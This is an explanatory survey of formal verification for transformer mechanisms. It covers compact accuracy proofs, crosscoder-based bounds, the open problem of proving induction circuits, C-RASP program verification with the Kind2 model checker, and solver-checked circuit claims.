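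Each proof combines a calculation on the weights with a theorem that, for any weights, the result is a lower bound on the true accuracy. A wrong account of the mechanism can therefore make the bound weak, but not false.

The first shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average. Take the input 12, 50, 7, 30. The related inputs contain 50, the final 30 and at most one other number, such as 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original input. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers, and the computation required grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the input is.

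Proofs that take less compute bound parts of the calculation separately and assume the worst case for each, which can lose a lot of information. Suppose two parts depend on the same token. For one token they contribute 10 and 0, and for another they contribute 0 and 10. The total is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0, as if the input held both tokens in the same place. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimums.

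| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| parts bounded separately, with the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| the same, without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the proofs that need less compute use simplifications that don't match the weights exactly, and must assume that whatever the simplifications leave out does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. Causal scrubbing instead uses random replacements, which measure typical damage.

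Even small approximation errors can ruin a proof. In the table of attention scores between tokens, the main pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one, so a rank-one approximation is nearly exact. But when Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices behind that table one by one, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when we multiply ordinary numbers. If four factors may each be off by 10%, their product may be off by 46%, but if the errors are independent, it is typically off by about 20%. Proving the smaller figure would require showing that the errors don't all go in the same direction, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't.

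Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for models whose score table was closer to rank one, so the bound partly measures how well the explanation fits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity. But a tight bound doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that works, and checking every input gives the tightest bound without any explanation.

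### From hand-written proofs to crosscoders

Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate a proof from a crosscoder, a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations at many layers from one shared set of features. Once this procedure is worked out, it should apply to any model that has a crosscoder.

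The proof moves through the model one layer at a time. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible reconstruction error before layer $l$, and the layer can magnify a difference by at most $K_l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{new error at layer } l .$$

With $K_l = 3$, an error can grow by a factor of 81 over four layers. Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. The researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on this overlap. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron for each token, a penalised crosscoder retained 63% of the benefit of its full reconstruction, while an ordinary one retained 10%.

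The bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The paper gives an explicit formula for the interaction error only in MLP layers, so a proof for an attention-only induction circuit would need a corresponding formula for attention.

### No compact proof for an induction circuit

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published compact proof for a trained induction circuit. Slides on compact proofs from the Topos Institute (2024) list induction heads as a toy model for the open problem of how to stop exponential growth with the number of layers.

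The one-hot circuit is easy to prove correct. If $\beta = 11.5$, the previous-token head is perfect, and one of 1,000 visible positions matches, the match gets 99% of the attention whatever the tokens are, so the correct token always has the largest logit.

In a trained head, the scores won't be exactly $\beta$ and 0. Suppose that each may be off by up to $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the match scores $\beta - \varepsilon$ and every other position scores $\varepsilon$, so the proof can guarantee only

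$$A_{\text{match}} \ge \frac{e^{\beta - 2\varepsilon}}{e^{\beta - 2\varepsilon} + n - 1} .$$

At $\varepsilon = 3$, the matching position gets only 20% of the attention in the worst case, which is too little to guarantee the right prediction. But if the match had no error and the other positions' errors were spread evenly between −3 and 3, the match would get about 97%. The head could therefore work almost perfectly even though the proof failed. Errors in the previous-token head would increase $\varepsilon$ further, because they enter the induction head's keys.

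The nearest formal results address other questions. The theorem of Sanford and colleagues limits what one-layer architectures can do, without analysing any trained weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on a trained model's attention for all inputs within a small distance of a given one. In its opening example, a two-head model solves an induction task perfectly. Ablation indicates that the heads are equally important, but gradients make one look much more sensitive, so a standard pruning method would remove the other. Bounds on attention near one input can reveal such a mistake, but they don't give the model's accuracy over all repeated sequences.

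### Verifying a program and verifying a model

Programs are easier to verify than weights. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic method for checking programs in C-RASP, a variant of RASP based on counting. For example, a C-RASP program can count the opening and closing brackets so far and reject a string if the closing brackets ever outnumber the opening ones.

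The method translates the program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and passes it to a model checker called Kind2. Kind2 can prove that a property holds for strings of every length, or return a string that violates the property if it fails. No method can settle every case, because the general problem is undecidable.

Jiang and colleagues used the checker to search for small programs equivalent to a given one, and added every counterexample to the search. They succeeded on 15 of 18 benchmarks within five minutes. In these cases, Kind2 took between 10 and 91 seconds of the time.

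The benchmark closest to induction, Next(Argmax), accepts a string only if every letter is a most frequent successor so far of the letter before it. This definition excludes "aab" because, after "aa", the only known successor of "a" is "a", but the next letter is "b". The program printed in the paper accepts "aab" because it counts only what follows "a" and needs just one suitable "a" anywhere in the string. If the experiment used the program as printed, Kind2 proved the new program equivalent to a specification that didn't match the benchmark's definition, a mistake that a model checker can't detect.

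Showing that a program is correct also establishes nothing about a trained model unless the model runs that program. Jiang and colleagues found their programs by searching for ones that fit labelled examples, not by extracting them from transformers. The decompiling method of Huang and colleagues starts from a trained model, but it accepts a program that disagrees with the model on up to a tenth of inputs. Even after verifying such a program, a proof about the model would need a second theorem to bound the difference between the program and the weights. That theorem would have to handle the same leftover errors as a compact proof.

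### When a bounded claim is enough

Some purposes don't require the exact mechanism. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) turns claims about circuits into statements that a solver can check on a fixed set of inputs. One circuit decides which quotation mark should close a quotation. It has three connections, and a program determines where its one attention head attends. For all 1,280 prompts in the set, the solver proved that the circuit gives the required answer and still gives it after small changes to the final residual stream. For each connection, the solver also found 640 cases showing that the connection is necessary.

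In a bracket task closely related to the quotation task, a circuit extracted from the model was exact only if it kept all 144 heads. Somani concludes that, at scale, researchers have to build the object they want to verify. The guarantee for the quotation circuit therefore covers a partly constructed mechanism, not one found intact in the trained weights.

If the set of inputs is small enough, running the model on each one proves what it outputs. Someone who only needs a model to copy certain serial numbers correctly can test them all and ignore the mechanism. The mechanism matters when the model will also get inputs that weren't tested. For example, tests on blocks of distinct tokens can't show that pointer arithmetic may go wrong once a token has had two different successors.
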